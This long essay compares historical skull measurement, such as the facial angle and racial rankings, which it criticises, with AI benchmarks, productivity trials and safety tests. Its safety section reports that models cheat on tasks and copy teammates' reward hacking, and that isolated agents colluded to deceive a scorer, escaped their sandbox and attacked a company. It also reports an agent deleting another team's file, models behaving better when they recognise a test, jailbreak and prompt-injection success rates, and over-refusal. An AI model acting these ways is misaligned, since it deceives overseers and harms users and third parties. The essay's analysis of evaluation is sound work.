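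Binet also worried that other people's judgements of a child were not independent. Parents who wanted their child to stay in an ordinary school would praise the child's understanding, while parents who wanted free board in an institution might coach the child to appear slow. Doctors listened to the parents and hardly looked at the child. He suggested that a doctor who had to pick out the slow children from a mixed group, without being told which they were, would make many mistakes.

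According to Chapuis-Ménard (2007), in *La psychologie individuelle et les signes physiques de l'intelligence chez Alfred Binet*, Binet kept measuring heads until 1910, although he had written in 1902 that the figures had no value by themselves. He also tested palm reading. A palm reader who saw only the hands of about thirty pupils, chosen from the best and the most backward, classified 63 per cent correctly. Teachers who judged photographs of twenty pupils' hands classified 54 per cent correctly. Guessing would average 50 per cent, and with thirty pupils a guesser would do as well as the palm reader about one time in ten. Binet thought hands might show some sign of intelligence, but in 1910 he concluded that children demonstrate their intelligence only by what they do with it.

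### What a weak correlation says about one person

Pearson and Binet measured the outside of the head, but brain scans have since let researchers compare the volume of the brain itself with scores on modern intelligence tests. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies, with 194 separate samples and more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which studies to include and how to combine them, so they repeated the analysis in many ways and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, mostly in the mid-0.20s.

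The estimate has shrunk over time, from a correlation of 0.51 in the first scanning study, of healthy men, to 0.33 in a combined analysis in 2005. Early studies of a question often report inflated results, partly because striking findings are easier to publish. For measurements of the outside of the head, *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites an estimate of about 0.19, somewhat higher than Pearson's. Pearson's may be lower partly because a degree class or a teacher's rating is a cruder measure than an intelligence test.

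So there is a real connection, but it says very little about any one person. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If someone's brain volume is one standard deviation above average, the best prediction of their IQ is 100 + 0.24 × 15, or 103.6. The standard deviation of the prediction error is

15 × √(1 − 0.24²) ≈ 14.6,

so 95 per cent of people with that brain volume will have an IQ between about 75 and 132. Without knowing the brain volume, we would have said between 71 and 129. The scan has moved the range by a few points and made it about two points narrower. To make it half as wide, the correlation would have to be 0.87.

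With a correlation of 0.24, the half of a population with larger brains would score nearly 6 points higher on average than the other half. A researcher can therefore detect the connection easily in a large sample, but an employer or teacher who used brain size to pick the higher scorer of two people would be wrong about 42 per cent of the time.

### Why this does not rescue the ranking

These results do not support the old ranking of peoples, because that ranking rested on the facial angle, which does not measure brain volume. Blanckaert reports that by about 1875, large sets of measurements had also shown that the angle varies by about the same amount within every people, so it could not support a ranking even by head shape.

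Second, a correlation among individuals in one population doesn't explain a difference between two populations. Within many rich countries taller people earn slightly more, but the Dutch are taller on average than Americans and don't earn more. Average braincase size seems to depend largely on climate, and the studies of brain volume don't show that a difference caused by climate affects thinking. Even within one population, the correlation doesn't show that a larger brain causes a higher score, since good nutrition in childhood might increase both.

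Third, comparing peoples would require a criterion that means the same thing for each. Identical questions do not make the same test for people with different schooling in different languages. Romero and colleagues note that attempts to make "culture-free" tests have basically failed. A difference in average scores could therefore come from schooling or familiarity with tests, and the criterion would again contain part of what it was supposed to check.

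### Benchmark scores and paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is one of the closest things to an outside criterion for AI models. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product animations, architectural plans and small games. Half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

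In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or 6 out of 240. Ordinary benchmark scores had not indicated that the figure would be so low. Romero and colleagues report that the best models scored 85 to 88 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which specialists average about 70. Models could therefore outscore specialists on these questions while remaining far behind professionals at professional work.

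The index then rose quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which would be 99 of the 240 projects. Benchmark scores also rose over this period, correctly indicating that models were becoming more capable. This is weaker evidence for any particular benchmark than it appears, because almost everything about AI models improved that year, and any two rising series will correlate.

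Comparing models at a single point in time is a harder test. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter, completed about 21 per cent of the freelance projects, according to the same announcement. ARC Prize had argued that its games make the same demands as real-world tasks. Astra did far better at paid work than any agent a year earlier, which fits that argument, but it still failed almost four projects out of five despite its nearly perfect score in the games. Claude Opus 5.5 also completed about 21 per cent. With 240 projects, each of these figures has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be luck.

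The Remote Labor Index is still a test, and developers can optimize for it like any other. It leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, as many jobs do. It is a good criterion for claims about self-contained freelance projects, but a partial one for claims about employment.

### Programmers with and without AI

A customer may care more about whether a model helps its staff than about what the model can do alone. Several research groups have tested whether AI helps programmers by randomly choosing who may use it.

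In an early trial, Peng and colleagues (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023) asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The task was short, started from scratch and had a program to check the result, much like the tasks in coding benchmarks of the time.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) describes a trial in which sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fix 62.3 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which come from similar projects. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use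 AI (95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent).

The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent. If METR had used their opinions as the criterion, it would have reported a speed-up, and the benchmark would have seemed to predict it. Their belief in the tool affected their judgement of the result, much as physiognomy affected judgements of intellect in 1795.

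The follow-up trial gave weak evidence of the opposite, that AI saves developers time. METR began it in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, and described it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial understated the benefit. METR considered the data unreliable for this reason and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

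These trials used models that are now far behind the best, so they can't show how much AI helps programmers in December 2026. They do show that models with good scores on a coding benchmark can help programmers a lot on a new, self-contained task and hinder them on a complicated project they already know. An expert who knows a project well may spend longer explaining a task to the model and correcting the result than doing the task alone.

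In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company as it gradually gave them an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained about 30 per cent, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant used an early GPT model, which would do very badly on the benchmarks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on, yet it helped new support agents more than the later model helped expert programmers. A benchmark score describes only the model, but how much the model helps also depends on what its user already knows.

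### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence that rising scores reflected real ability comes from mathematics, where AI produced or helped produce proofs that nobody had found before. Sceptics had long been able to say that models did well on competition problems because they had seen similar ones, but that cannot fully explain success on unsolved problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes its models' proof, the same month, of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about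 how sharply waves can focus. In November came an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

As a criterion, these problems avoid most of the faults described so far. Mathematicians posed them long before language models existed, so no developer could have chosen them to suit a model. The training data could not have contained the answers. OpenAI also published versions of the first two proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step, so their acceptance could not have depended on fluent writing. The mathematics benchmarks had given a broadly correct indication of ability, and anyone who dismissed them as memorisation was wrong.

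One proof is enough to show that a model can solve a problem of that difficulty, but the proofs are less informative about how often models succeed. Estimating a success rate requires counting failures too, and few developers list the problems their models tried and failed to solve. Galton's memories of large-headed physicists were useless for the same reason. Mathematicians could estimate the rate by choosing a hundred open problems in advance and recording whether models solve each one.

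Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. If it makes 5,000 attempts and the proof checker Lean checks them all, the probability of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. A lawyer who asked the same model for 5,000 versions of a contract would have to read them to find the good one. Developers can also use a proof checker during training to reward correct reasoning millions of times. No comparable program exists for judging a contract, a diagnosis or a building plan.

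The proofs therefore support a strong claim about mathematics and a reasonable expectation about other work that a program can check, but not a claim about all fields. The freelance projects are direct evidence against that broader claim. In the month of the Riemann proof, the best system on the Remote Labor Index still fell below a professional's standard on nearly six projects in ten. A law firm that wants to know whether a model can draft its contracts could have it draft fifty that the firm's lawyers have already written, then ask other lawyers to compare the two versions without knowing who wrote which.

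## Judging scores that are meant to show safety

One proof is enough to show that a model can prove a hard theorem, because a claim of ability only means that the model does something at least sometimes, under suitable conditions. Safety claims are usually broader: the model almost never does something, under any conditions it is likely to meet. One failure can refute such a claim, but no number of good results can prove it, because the model may fail in a situation nobody tried.

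It is much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it is safe. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at least once on nine of ten long hacking scenarios, so it can do this kind of work, however it performs elsewhere.

Lavater judged virtue as well as intelligence from a person's profile. Safety tests at least sample what a model does, but circumstances affect behaviour more than they affect ability. A cashier who can add up during training can also add up in the shop, but never stealing in front of the manager doesn't show that the cashier won't steal when left alone.

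### Five traits with one name

Developers and evaluators use the word "safety" for at least five constructs.

| Construct | A typical test | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Ask for a phishing email | Whether the model also refuses harmless requests |
| Resisting manipulation | Try to trick the model into breaking its rules | Whether a cleverer trick would work |
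| Honesty | Ask the model what it did, then check the log | Whether it is honest about things nobody can check |
| Not cheating | Set a task that has a forbidden shortcut | Whether it would take a more tempting shortcut |
| Lacking dangerous abilities | Ask questions that require dangerous knowledge | Whether the model knew more than it revealed |

A model can do well on one safety measure and badly on another. A weak model may agree to help build a weapon without knowing how, so it fails the refusal test but lacks the dangerous ability. A strong model may know how and refuse. Cheating and dishonesty are also separate faults, since a model could cheat and then admit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the British AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it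 when asked.

The form of a test also affects what its score shows. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses six safety benchmarks. HarmBench has 400 items, and a judge decides whether the model's reply is harmful. SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in several languages, and the biology part of WMDP has 1,273 about hazardous knowledge. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly has shown that it can identify the safe option, but it may still act differently when working on a task, just as a driver who passed the written exam may still speed.

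### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose an evaluator has chosen one of these constructs, runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. Suppose also that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A model that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass all of 300 trials about one time in twenty. If a model passes them all, the evaluator can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. A 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses.

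When a model passes every trial, the highest failure rate consistent with the results is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. That limit is 1 per cent after 300 trials and 0.1 per cent after 3,000, and reaching one in a million takes about three million. The true rate could be anywhere below the limit, including zero. Whether a limit of 1 per cent is acceptable depends on the harm, since it allows 10,000 failures in a million uses, which a company might tolerate if they were rude replies but not if they were deleted databases.

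Small tests are especially poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a million uses will produce about 100 failures, but a test of 300 trials has only a 3 per cent chance of finding one or more.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 60 scenarios run five times each, and the model always behaves the same way each time it runs a scenario, the evaluator has only 60 independent cases, and the upper limit is nearly 5 per cent.

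### When people use the model differently

Even this limit applies only if real use resembles the test. Attackers are the clearest exception, because they search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random, and they try again when one fails. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt to the model. He describes a public competition in which people attacked 50 agents. Only about one chat in 25 produced a violation, but the attackers' success rate was 100 per cent, presumably because they could keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 4 per cent chance of working, 100 attempts have about a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

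Attackers also differ in skill. The security company Gray Swan, which runs these competitions, gives totals for 26 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 per cent of the messages broke a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up early, but an average over all participants probably understates the danger from a skilled attacker.

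An agent's behaviour can also change when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. An evaluator who tested such agents one at a time could find almost no cheating and miss how often they would cheat in a team.

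Evaluators sometimes fail to keep agents apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, looking for ways to deceive the scoring program. Agents in that test also broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

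Instructions make a large difference as well. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. The average cheating rate was 33.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt and 8.5 per cent with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to. A company that writes its own instructions can't assume either figure applies to its staff's work.

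### The charge of safetywashing

A second difficulty is that a safety score may mostly reflect general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), an early large study of this problem, scored dozens of models on general capability and calculated how closely those scores matched the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, and also with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety, which the study called "safetywashing".

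"Safetywashing" proposed defining AI safety as a set of goals that researchers can separate, in the data, from general improvements in capability. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, so if a safety benchmark improves along with general capability, money set aside for safety research may do more good elsewhere.

But a safety gain that comes from capability can still be real. A model that knows more about drug interactions will give fewer dangerous answers about them, and patients benefit even if the developer was only trying to build a more capable model. The high score misleads people when they take it as evidence of something else, such as how hard the developer worked on safety or what the model would do if someone asked for help with a poisoning.

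The correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't establish that the safety benchmarks measure capability. Both scores could rise with a developer's resources, as scores on unrelated tasks could. Comparing models of similar capability that had different safety training would help separate the two explanations.

### What the 2026 studies found

Desai and colleagues found that the label on a safety benchmark is a poor guide to its results. Correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label (refusal, social bias or recognising unsafe text) were often close to zero or negative, unlike those between capability benchmarks with the same label. The individual answers supported this finding, since giving each benchmark its own ability score improved predictions by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label, compared with 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label.

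A developer who reports a good "refusal" score on one benchmark therefore can't assume that the model would score well on another. What counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the standard someone applies, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. A nurse and an anonymous stranger might ask the same question about a lethal dose, and a good model might answer only the nurse. If refusal is several things, developers should say which ones they tested.

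Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models generally looked less safe. Safetywashing, in which capable models get safety scores they haven't earned, explains only part of this pattern.

Refusal and over-refusal were also closely connected, in that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Desai and colleagues treat the two as clearly distinct because separate scores improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pairing. But their single-score method can't represent two benchmarks that measure one trait in opposite directions. Both kinds of benchmark may largely measure a general reluctance to answer.

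A customer needs a model's refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests to find out whether it can tell them apart. Suppose one model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and 40 per cent of harmless ones, and another refuses 95 per cent and 5 per cent. The first scores higher on a benchmark that counts only refusals of harmful requests, but the second would serve most customers better.

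Scores on BBQ, the test of social bias, partly depend on reasoning. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell from the passage. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing missing information. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers report when they release a commercial model.

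Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has nearly the opposite fault. Models use details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and larger gaps between groups result in a worse score. A model that has learned more about existing inequality may produce larger gaps and therefore score worse.

Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis found one dimension for general reasoning and one for safety, and it separates the benchmarks more neatly. The table gives the correlation of five safety benchmarks with each dimension. It reverses the sign of Ai2's figures for the safety dimension, which apparently runs from safe to unsafe, so that a positive number means safer.

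| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly disguised harmful requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Harmful requests and harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

General reasoning accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in BBQ scores (0.85²), and the safety dimension accounts for almost none. WMDP scores also follow reasoning closely, but in reverse, because a model scores better when it fails to supply dangerous knowledge. This is expected of a test of dangerous ability. A weak model's good score supports the claim that it knows little about making biological weapons, but doesn't show that its developer took more care.

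Even a benchmark that follows the safety dimension closely can contain questions unrelated to it. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted material, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and Ai2 found that these had much less to do with safety than requests for phishing emails. In its audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* rejects a single trait as the explanation for HarmBench results and prefers a model with three traits.

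The high correlations for HarmBench and WildJailbreak are only partly reassuring. Ai2's software derived the safety dimension from ten benchmarks, most of which test whether models comply with harmful requests or produce offensive text. None tests whether an agent cheats on a long task. "Safety" in this analysis therefore means something close to refusal, and a model that excels at refusing could still delete a user's files.

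### Gray Swan's cheating score

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in early December 2026, covers some of this missing behaviour. One of its 17 safety benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring program or reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, without filing a report.

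OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least among the 20 models, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent.

The figures are good evidence of what happened in these scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be small, but its lead over Grok 4.7 is far too large to be luck.

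Using the figures to predict cheating on other tasks is harder. Each one is an average over 25 scenarios, which are not a random sample of office work. An average of 0.8 per cent could mean that a model cheats in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating much more often than 0.8 per cent of the time. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so customers can check for this.

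The measured rate of cheating also depends on how well someone looks for it. NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Kouremetis later audited 1,518 records of models at work and found that 37.1 per cent of all passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. The two figures cover different models and count different things, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower limits because its automated search may have missed some cases. Any search that can miss cases favours models that hide their cheating well.

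AISI's findings give some support for treating the score as a measure of a general disposition to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's view that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability". The cheating rate is therefore probably not just an inverted capability score. But cheating rates can fall by three quarters when the prompt changes, or rise from rare to nearly universal when a teammate cheats, so they don't seem to reflect a fixed trait.

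People have also treated cheating on small tasks as a warning about how a model will behave when the stakes are higher. The headline of Cawley (2026) quotes this view: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for it. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the research doesn't support the inference that a model that rarely cheats on small tasks will behave well when more is at stake.

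The cheating score is weakest as a measure of overall safety. Models ranked quite differently when Gray Swan tested them for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent. In the ranking for not cheating, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the first seven places.

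Users complain less often about cheating than about other kinds of misbehaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. Reward hacking, the technical name for this kind of cheating, accounted for 6.0 per cent, compared with 43.4 per cent for overeagerness and 17.2 per cent for destructive actions. Gray Swan's definition is broader than the website's and would include the deleted file, so its score covers more than 6 per cent of these complaints, though it is hard to say how much more.

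### Models that recognise a test

All of these scores depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. But leading models can often detect a test from clues such as an oddly tidy set of files, a fictional company or a temptation that is too convenient. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a March 2026 Anthropic report about such awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 during a web-browsing benchmark.

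Recognising a test doesn't affect a model's score unless it changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, the score overstates its safety. Suppose a model fails in 5 per cent of real uses, but recognises 90 per cent of test cases and never fails in those. Its failure rate in testing is 0.1 × 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. It then has about a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, in which case an evaluator will put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 per cent, a fifth of the true rate. More trials of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.5 per cent more precise.

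Developers train models on many exercises that resemble safety tests and reward good behaviour in them, so a model may learn to behave well just in situations of that kind, even if it is not plotting anything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

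Evaluators can look for the effect by varying how realistic the tests are and comparing the results, or by checking tests against records of ordinary use. They can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may mention that the task looks like a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the company's safety testing, calls for ways of auditing a model that go beyond reading its reasoning.

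### What the tests are good for

Developers and evaluators can accept nearly all of this and still have good reason to run the tests, because faults are easier to prove than safety. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. This shows that the agents can do so, however representative the test was, and their developers can start looking for the cause.

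Tests are also useful for comparing versions of a model. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace settings, such as losing data or getting around controls. As with rankings, errors that affect both versions equally largely cancel out. They don't if the newer version is better at recognising tests or had more training on similar ones. The comparison is more convincing when the newer model also does better on tests its developer has never seen.

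Independent testers can supply safety scores. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a company planning to run a freely downloadable model for its own staff wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. He also hopes that public rankings will make developers compete on safety as well as capability.

Outside testers have their own incentives. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's science and independence.

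A safety result is more useful when evaluators state how hard they tried to make the model fail. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, below an estimated $14,000. That figure offers some reassurance to a company worried about casual attackers, but a company that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service needs a much more expensive test.

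## Deciding whether to repair, narrow or drop a measure

An evaluator who finds that a score doesn't support the claim people base on it can repair the measure, claim less for it, or stop using it. Anthropologists had the same options with the facial angle, and from the 1840s to the 1870s they mostly chose to repair it. The ranking of peoples continued after the repairs.

### How the angle lost its standing

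Averages from actual skulls did not fit well with the figures that authors had been copying from one another. Morton's 138 Native American skulls averaged 75 degrees. Adolphe Bourgarel, a French surgeon serving in the Pacific, measured 57 skulls from New Caledonia, which averaged 74. Europeans of the time thought of New Caledonians as cannibals, yet their average was within a degree of Camper's figure for his Chinese skull (though Bourgarel used a later version of the angle). The naturalist Karl Vogt, in lectures that appeared in French in 1865, still gave 60 to 70 degrees for Africans, a range White had introduced with a "perhaps" in 1799.

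Anthropologists were slow to adopt averages, partly because many of them were looking for the original, unmixed type of each people. They believed that a few well-chosen skulls preserved this type and that the rest departed from it. Anyone who selects skulls this way is likely to find the type they expected, because they have set aside the skulls that don't fit.

The facial angles of Jacquart's medical colleagues differed by up to twenty degrees. This variation was harder to explain away, because the men belonged to one profession and, by the standards of the day, to one race. Naturalists at the Paris museum who believed in a common human origin welcomed the result because it agreed with Blumenbach's claim, made sixty years earlier, that members of a single people could differ widely.

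Other critics looked at the two ends of the facial line. The upper end was usually the bump between the eyebrows. The bone there can contain large air spaces, so how far the bump projects doesn't depend only on the front of the brain, as anatomists had assumed. Morton noted that a head with a sharply sloping forehead could measure 80 degrees from the bump but perhaps only 65 along the forehead. In 1853 Henri Hollard observed that a line ending at the base of the nose instead of the teeth was as upright on African heads as on most European ones. So most of the difference that people had read as intellect was in the few centimetres between the nose and the teeth.

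In 1874 Paul Topinard, who worked in Broca's laboratory, collected the criticisms in thirty pages and added measurements of his own. He used the version of the angle whose lines meet just below the nose, and the labels in the table are his.

| Topinard's group | Average angle |
|---|---|
| White | 77.67° |
| Yellow | 75.61° |
| Black, Africa | 75.24° |
| Black, Oceania | 74.86° |

The highest and lowest group averages are less than three degrees apart. Topinard had also found that the height of the ear opening could vary by a centimetre within a group, which he estimated changes the angle by six degrees. Suppose that individuals typically differ from their group's average by five degrees. Someone given one European and one African skull would then be right about 63 per cent of the time if they guessed that the one with the larger angle was European. The angle varied by about the same amount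 within every group, so no angle could be called characteristic of any one group. Topinard asked whether anyone could build a doctrine on such small differences. He then asked what remained in the angle's favour and answered, "Nothing, it seems to me."

### Better instruments for the same belief

According to Blanckaert, anthropologists from the 1840s put questions of technique ahead of "philosophical" ones about what the angle meant, though they went on debating both. Broca and others designed goniometers to meet the objection that observers judged by eye. Because critics also objected that the ear opening varied in height, Broca proposed in 1862 to take the lower line from the base of the skull instead. Both responses were sensible, but neither provided evidence that the angle had anything to do with intellect.

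Broca's reply to Topinard is the clearest case. He gave up the version of the angle that Topinard had tested and defended Camper's original, because it showed a difference of six or seven degrees between Europeans and Africans, about four more than Topinard had found. Camper's facial line goes down to the teeth and Topinard's stops below the nose, so the extra degrees presumably came from the teeth and the bone that holds them. Broca wanted to keep the angle because it was one of the few skull measurements that arranged peoples in the order he had accepted since 1859. A measure chosen because it agrees with a ranking can't then be evidence for that ranking.

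The angle therefore stayed in the textbooks. Broca's 1875 instructions still taught it. According to Sommer's *Codifying a Diagrammatics of ‘Race’* (2024), they also listed the address of a man in Paris who sold practice skulls with the reference lines already drawn, for twenty-five francs. In England, Joseph Barnard Davis made more than 25,000 measurements on his 1,474 skulls and opened his catalogue of them by denying that humans had a single origin.

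Even Topinard kept the wider belief, and Theories of Race quotes his view that craniometry was evidence of "the original plurality of the principal groups". The English edition of his *Anthropology* was still in print in 1894, with one chapter on a "zoological" facial angle for comparing humans with animals and another on prognathism in human races. Its translator, a former pupil of Prichard, wrote in the preface that he did not necessarily share Topinard's opinions and still believed in a common human origin.

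In the 1850s, other critics pointed out that the jaws and the braincase vary independently, so the angle could not measure intelligence. Blanckaert writes that this objection challenged the basis for reading minds from skulls. The ranking itself also had opponents. According to Sommer, the abolitionist Frederick Douglass criticised Morton at length in an 1854 speech at an Ohio college and cited Prichard to argue that the peoples of Africa were one great branch of the human family. French naturalists who shared Prichard's view also used the technical objections to the angle as arguments for equality. But an anthropologist who preferred the hierarchy could accept every technical objection and look for another measurement.

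Blanckaert concludes that the angle disappeared precisely when anthropologists had shown that it could not serve their ideological purposes. Broca's behaviour fits this conclusion well, but the conclusion is a little unfair to Topinard, who shared much of Broca's outlook yet published good statistical reasons for dropping the angle. Popular writers were slower to give up the angle, and in 1886 the astronomer Camille Flammarion was still telling readers that "inferior" races formed a transition between apes and Europeans.

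### What the angle can still describe

The angle describes the slope of a profile and, within limits, how far the jaws project. Brace's encyclopedia entry *Facial Angle* explains the limits in evolutionary terms. Natural selection acts separately on the size of the braincase and the size of the teeth, and either can change the angle. Brace thinks the difference between apes and people in Camper's plate almost certainly comes from the brain, and the difference between living human groups almost certainly from the teeth. If so, Cuvier and Geoffroy's inference from species to peoples failed because differences in the angle had different causes in the two comparisons.

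Orthodontists still measure angles on a profile. Since the 1930s they have measured them on X-rays taken from the side, with the source about five feet from the middle of the head and the film 15 centimetres beyond it. This setup enlarges everything in the middle plane of the head by about 10 per cent but leaves the angles there unchanged.

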